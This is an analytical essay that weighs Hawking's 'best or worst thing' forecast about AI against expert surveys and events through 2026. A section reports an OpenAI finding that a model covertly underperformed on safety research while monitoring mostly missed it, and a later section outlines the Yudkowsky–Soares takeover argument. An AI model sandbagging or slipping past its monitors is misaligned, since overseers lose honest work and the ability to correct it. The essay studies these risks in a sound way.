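Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September. He added the last two rows and argued that for 92.5% of the fellows superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". According to the article's subtitle, few of the people who should really know believe AI is a threat to humanity. Others repeated the inference. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* summarized their view as "Not much", although Etzioni had not asked the fellows whether a superintelligence would be malign.

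The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, Hawking's co-author in 2014, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main objection was that an expert's estimate of when superintelligence will arrive does not show whether that expert considers it dangerous. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the experts who saw no threat. Bostrom's case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did not require the technology to be close either. Dafoe and Russell wrote that if a danger more than 25 years away is not worth discussing, we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

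Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell noted that Etzioni could equally have reported that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. "Inevitable" is slightly too strong, since people can expect something without thinking it inevitable, but the example shows how much the choice of headline mattered. They also cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

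Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's question could not support his conclusion, but their own evidence was weaker than it sounds. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and that more than half of those who responded saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 of the 100 responded, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people.

Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said all three agreed that data was needed and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that "time will tell" about their remaining differences, but did not answer the point that he had never asked about a threat.

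In an interview the same year, quoted by Carmichael (2016) in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, he had already conceded that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more, but he denied that it was urgent. As evidence of how limited AI still was, he cited a contest his institute had run in which no team's program scored above 60% on the multiple-choice part of a science exam for 13- and 14-year-olds. Hawking's own timeframe in May 2015 had been "within the next 100 years", so the two men roughly agreed about dates but disagreed about whether a danger that distant called for work now.

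The survey can't settle this, because the answer "more than 25 years" covers both 30 years and 500. Research begun in 2016 would be very useful if AI were 30 years away, but might be largely obsolete if it were 500. Carmichael reported that many of the fellows would have chosen "several centuries" if they could.

### Testing the forecast against expert opinion

Two other surveys did include questions about outcomes, so their results allow a rough test of Hawking's best-or-worst forecast. Someone who fully accepted the forecast would assign no probability to outcomes between the two extremes.

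Dafoe and Russell had cited the earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in conferences on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. They asked respondents to suppose that machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity. In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers nearly the same question, but about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In both surveys respondents assumed that such AI would exist, which fits reading Hawking's sentence as a claim about what happens if powerful AI arises.

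| Long-run effect on humanity | All 170 replies, 2012–13 (mean) | 29 most-cited authors, 2012–13 (mean) | Machine-learning researchers, 2016 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance good | 28% | 40% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 13% | 13% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 18% | 8% | 5% |
| The two extremes together | 42% | 28% | 25%, out of a total of 80% |

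In every column, more than half of the probability lies between the two extremes. The most-cited authors thought the most likely outcome was good on balance but not extremely good, a possibility Hawking had excluded. So these experts did not, on average, share his forecast. They did take both extremes seriously, and the most-cited authors' mean estimate of 8% for existential catastrophe is not reassuring.

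The 2016 column gives medians, which don't have to add up to 100% and can be far from the means. If nine researchers give extinction a 2% chance and one gives it 80%, the median is 2% but the mean is 9.8%. The fall from 18% to 5% for an extremely bad outcome therefore doesn't show that researchers had become less worried. Scaling the 2016 figures up to 100% would give the extremes about 31% in total, but this is only a rough guide.

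Müller and Bostrom's results also depend on whom they surveyed. Participants in the conferences on general AI supplied 72 of the 170 replies and assigned a 52% probability to the extreme outcomes, much more than any other group did. People who go to such conferences probably find dramatic outcomes more plausible than most researchers do.

Of the people invited, 31% answered the first survey and 21% answered the second. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom because he considered the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". They pressed 28 others who had not replied and got three more answers, which gave no sign that those who had not replied expected human-level machines later than those who had. But three answers are too few to show much, and Müller and Bostrom compared only dates, not views on good and bad outcomes. Grace and colleagues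 found that the people who ignored their survey had more citations on average than those who answered, though they judged the difference small.

"Extremely good" is also a much lower bar than "the best thing ever to happen to humanity". The wording of the option, given in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), included "rapid growth in human flourishing" as an example, and several countries had that in the second half of the twentieth century. Some of the 20% or 24% in the top row must therefore belong to futures that are wonderful but not the best thing ever. At the other end, a few respondents may have used "on balance bad" for a disaster worse than the Black Death that stops short of extinction. The first error is probably larger, so support for Hawking's forecast was probably even lower than the table suggests.

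It is also doubtful that anyone can answer such questions well. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better than people, the median answer was 40 years away. When they asked other respondents for the chance that this would happen within 40 years, the median was 30%, though consistent answers would have put it at about 50%. The blog Slate Star Codex concluded that the survey mainly shows that "AI researchers are really unsure". If rewording a question about timing can change the answers this much, we shouldn't put much weight on a few percentage points in answers about humanity's long-run fate.

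The same respondents supported Hawking's call for research more than his forecast. The 2016 survey included Russell's summary of the danger from a highly capable AI whose objective does not match human values, which Hawking had described in much the same way on Reddit. About 70% of respondents thought this was a problem of at least moderate importance. Nearly half wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and only 12% wanted less. However, 63% thought work on Russell's problem was less valuable at the time than work on other problems in the field. The survey's definition of safety research was also broad, including work on policy and on making AI systems understandable. The Centre had a similar mixture of long-term and nearer-term work, so the answers support a centre of that kind more than one devoted to extinction risk.

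### Hawking's last statements

At a technology conference in Lisbon in 2017, Hawking again raised the third possibility he had mentioned in Beijing, that AI might leave people "ignored" and side-lined. Some of the researchers who ticked "more or less neutral" may have had a similar outcome in mind, though people who permanently lost their influence over the future would probably not call it neutral. Adding this possibility makes Hawking's position more believable but also vaguer, since it now excludes few futures.

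Critics were still responding to Hawking's 2014 remarks. In the BBC interview *Prof Winfield*, broadcast at the end of October 2017, the robot ethicist Alan Winfield called a takeover by robots "an extraordinarily unlikely event" and said the bigger danger was "artificial stupidity". He told people to worry about jobs, the use of AI in weapons, and standards for driverless cars, care robots and medical diagnosis. Hawking had also listed jobs and weapons among his concerns at Cambridge, but Winfield disputed the last item on that list, an AI with a will of its own.

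Hawking died in March 2018, and his last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, came out that October. In the chapter on AI he returned to the two outcomes and added a reason for starting early that was not in the Cambridge speech. He wrote that people learned to live with fire by making mistakes and then inventing the fire extinguisher, but that with strong AI, as with nuclear weapons, they may get only one chance. Obama had hoped that later generations would see the problem coming and figure it out, but that works only if they can recover from the first serious mistake.

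## The forecast and the warnings from 2018 to December 2026

When Hawking died, the AI landmark he had cited in Cambridge was still a program that could only play Go. By December 2026, enough had happened to check most of the speech's smaller claims, but not its forecast that AI would be either the best or the worst thing for humanity.

### Progress and disease

Hawking said that AI's achievements so far would surely pale beside those of the coming decades. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified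 it as correct the next day.

In autumn 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked AI researchers when AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem of this kind, such as the Riemann hypothesis or another Millennium Prize problem. Their aggregate answer was 27 years, but it took about three. The record supports Hawking's claim about progress, and the progress came much sooner than his claim required.

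Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers. A system could be superhuman at mathematics and still be worse than most people at looking after a sick relative, so mathematical results alone don't show that powerful AI has arrived.

On disease, Hawking predicted only that people would aim to eradicate it, which was a safe prediction. A more useful test is whether AI is producing cures, and that is still undecided. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a Phase 3 trial a dose of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI. The company announced this in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (2026) and called it the first such trial of a drug from generative AI. Phase 3 trials test whether a drug works in a large group of patients, so starting one doesn't show that it does. The lead investigator expects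 approval to take three or four years if all goes well. Even then, doctors would have a treatment for one disease, and it would be hard to say how much sooner they got it because of AI.

### Weapons

The clearest reported case of an autonomous weapon killing people comes from Ukraine. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), relaying a *New Scientist* report, a Ukrainian drone maker confirmed that two years earlier ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut with orders to destroy everything they encountered. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. The signatories of the July 2015 open letter had used an armed quadcopter as their example and said such weapons were years away, not decades, so their forecast looks accurate if the report is true. But this was a single test, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026)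 still treated it as unconfirmed in August.

Most military AI does less than this. In Ukraine, it recognises and tracks targets and steers drones over the last stretch of their flight, but it typically doesn't find, select and attack targets by itself, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The United States used AI differently in its war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Its Maven Smart System, built on software from the company Palantir, combines intelligence and recommends targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours. One was a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

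The Pentagon has not released its findings, so the public account of what went wrong comes mainly from people who described the inquiry to Bloomberg. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarise it roughly as follows:

- The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American records still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.
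- Satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. Some analysts noticed, but nobody corrected the main targeting database.
- Maven included the site among its recommendations for the first day.
- Some staff trusted the recommendations too much, and the specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

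On this account, Maven was not an autonomous weapon, because it fed a process in which people made the decisions. The weapons were cruise missiles, which the 2015 letter had explicitly excluded from its definition. But the distinction between proposing a target and choosing it matters less when people have little time to disagree. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. The actual time per target would have differed, because many people work in parallel and plan some strikes in advance. Still, Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the time for review was "exceedingly small".

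This disaster fits Maggie Boden's warning at the launch about AI's limitations and "uncritical use" better than Hawking's warning about powerful weapons. The targeting system worked fast from a faulty record, and too few people checked it.

Governments have not agreed on any binding limits on AI weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that a week of UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The UN Secretary-General had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026, and seven countries had proposed starting them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that decisions needed consensus and Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Max Tegmark, Hawking's co-author in 2014, complained that states had settled for talking about the issue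 "for the 14th year". Hawking's warning about weapons has partly come true. Activists told ABC News that armed drones had struck targets independently in a few conflicts, but that nobody had deployed them widely.

### Oppression

Governments were watching their citizens long before AI, so the test of Hawking's second warning is whether AI makes control easier. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found good evidence that it does in China. The study compared records of local unrest with government purchases of facial-recognition AI. After unrest, local authorities bought more of it. Where they had bought more, conditions that usually bring people onto the streets, such as good weather, led to less unrest than elsewhere. Because the police can't control the weather, this comparison makes it less likely that the quiet places would have been quiet anyway.

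In democracies, the evidence so far concerns what governments might do. In February 2026 the US Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the department had threatened to drop the company and label it a supply chain risk. The department replied that it had no interest in either use, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions.

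The dispute shows how few people settle such questions, though it doesn't show that anyone used Claude to oppress people. If the department wins, officials decide within existing law, and if Anthropic wins, a company's managers impose limits that no voter chose. Hawking's phrase about the few and the many could describe either outcome. His warning has proved right about one authoritarian state, but remains undecided for most other places.

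### The economy

In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income earned from producing the country's output. That put 2026 on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times's *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026). Meanwhile, the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%. This looks like the outcome Hawking feared on Reddit, in which machines produce more and their owners keep the gains.

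But it's hard to say how much of this is due to AI. The share going to workers had been falling, with interruptions, for decades before chatbots existed. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a rise of 2.1% over the year, near the bottom of the range for the previous two years.

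AI could have reduced the workers' share in another way. Axios attributed the upward revision of the growth figure partly to business investment in AI, in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Much of the money spent on chips and data centres goes to companies with large profits and few employees, so a building boom may raise profits faster than wages even if AI replaces no one. That effect could end when the boom does. A falling workers' share in a fast-growing economy is at most an early sign of the "great disruption" Hawking predicted.

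### A conflict with human wishes

In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that one of its models had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitoring had mostly missed this. OpenAI linked the underperformance to the model's ethical doubts but did not find the exact cause.

This finding gives some support to the milder reading of Hawking's last danger, an AI with aims its makers never intended. Nobody at OpenAI asked for the behaviour, and the model did not disclose it. But "a will of its own" suggests an aim that persists across situations, and the finding concerns the quality of work on particular kinds of task. The model's doubts may also come from its training. Developers want models to be both ethical and obedient, and a model that does badly at work it treats as unethical may be putting one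 of those wishes above the other. That is a real problem, especially if it happens covertly, but it is far from the drive to survive and gain resources that Omohundro described. Hawking said only that such a conflict "could" arise, and the evidence makes this more plausible than it was in 2016.

### What researchers expected in 2023

None of this settles whether powerful AI will end up at one of Hawking's extremes. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. It repeated the 2016 question about the long-run effects of machines that outdo people at every task. The answers were spread widely:

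- 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.
- 64% gave some probability to both extremes.
- 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at least a 5% chance. For 38% it was at least 10%, and for one in ten at least 25%.
- Even among the optimists, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least that much.

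These answers fit Hawking's "we do not yet know which" well, but not his claim that the outcome will be one of the two extremes. The average probability that researchers assigned to those extremes had fallen slightly since 2022, although they now expected such machines to arrive 13 years earlier than they had forecast then.

The survey also included three more direct questions for different groups of respondents, each about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species.

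| Cause of the catastrophe | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The estimate in the second row shouldn't be higher than the one in the first, because any catastrophe caused by people losing control of advanced AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances. Mentioning a specific way for things to go wrong probably made disaster easier to imagine. The difference between 5% and 10% seems to come mostly from the wording, and only 15% of the people invited took part in the survey.

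### The case for the middle and the case for an extreme

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for an outcome between Hawking's two extremes in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that people can keep control of AI and that its effects will arrive over decades. A normal technology can still be important, since they count electricity and the internet as examples.

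Their main argument is that AI's effects spread more slowly than its abilities improve. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but companies then have to build products, and other organisations have to adopt them and reorganise their work. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories around it, which took decades. Where mistakes can kill people, rules and liability slow adoption further. They therefore think that power wouldn't increase suddenly even if ability did.

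They also doubt that superhuman ability would be decisive in every field. Chess can be played far better than humans play it, but they predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think control doesn't depend on giving an AI perfect goals, because people can also restrict its access, audit it and build in ways to shut it down.

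Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, expects an extreme. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Developers don't write a modern AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well in training.
2. Many different goals would produce the same good scores, so the AI will probably end up with goals that nobody intended.
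3. For the reasons Omohundro gave, the AI would then seek resources that people also use, and people might try to stop it.
4. A superintelligence would win the resulting conflict, and nobody would get a second attempt.

The fourth step gives a reason, missing from Hawking's speech, why control should fail completely or not at all. People most often dispute the second step. At a Harvard event in March 2026, the physicist Greg Kestin asked Soares whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing, and so may be better at interpreting what people want. This helps if the difficulty is getting an AI to understand what people want, but much less if the AI already understands and still aims at something else.

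Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%. This survey is newer than the 2023 one but can't replace it, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and they were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The survey is better evidence of how well the argument persuades newcomers than of whether it is right.

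Both sides can cite evidence from the record to December 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor can point to AI that solves famous mathematical problems while output per hour grows at an ordinary rate, which is consistent with a long delay between ability and effect. Soares can point to OpenAI's finding that a model behaved in a way nobody had asked for and that monitors, one of the safeguards Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, mostly missed it. But they mainly disagree about whether a system far more capable than people could get around slow institutions instead of waiting for them to adopt it. Neither productivity figures nor one model's poor work can settle this, because nobody has built such a system.

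Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, Hawking's forecast isn't clearly wrong. Someone who thinks electricity was among the best things ever to happen to humanity might say the same of a normal technology that turned out somewhat better, though the forecast would then be much less dramatic.

### The Centre's own research

Some of the Centre's scholars studied why people talk about AI in this two-sided way. Stephen Cave, then its executive director, and Kanta Dihal examined about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019). They found four hopes, each with a matching fear:

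| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: people change so much that they lose their humanity |
| Ease: freedom from work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people any more |
| Gratification: machines satisfy every desire | Alienation: people stop needing each other |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns on its owners |

In each pair, the fear comes from the hope going too far. For example, a machine that can free someone from work can also take their job. This may help explain why Hawking's sentence sounded natural to so many people, even though most of the experts surveyed put more weight on outcomes between the best and the worst. The familiarity of the story is not evidence against the forecast.

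*"Scary Robots"* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) then surveyed a representative sample of the British public on these eight ideas. Only two, that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life, produced more excitement than concern. Respondents also felt they had no control over how AI developed, which complicates Hawking's claim that the outcome depends on what "we" learn.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh addressed another division. One group of researchers worried about present problems such as bias, privacy and jobs, another worried about much more capable future systems, and each often treated the other's concerns as a distraction. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the problems are connected because the rules governments make now and the methods researchers develop for today's systems will shape how people handle later ones.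 At Minab, for example, officers relied on recommendations that arrived faster than they could properly check them, and more capable systems would make that problem harder.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) went further in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, arguing that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up several separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are and how extreme. Facial recognition already exists, for instance, but if it helped a government stay in power for a century, its effects would be both distant and extreme. Hawking's list of four dangers had included weapons, oppression and an AI with its own will without saying how they were related, and this work began to explain the connections.

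In September 2025, the home page of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence still displayed Hawking's forecast as the first of four quotations, together with "We do not yet know which" and his sentence about how crucial the Centre's research would be. The quotation did not include his four dangers. Boden's warning about AI's limitations appeared directly below it.
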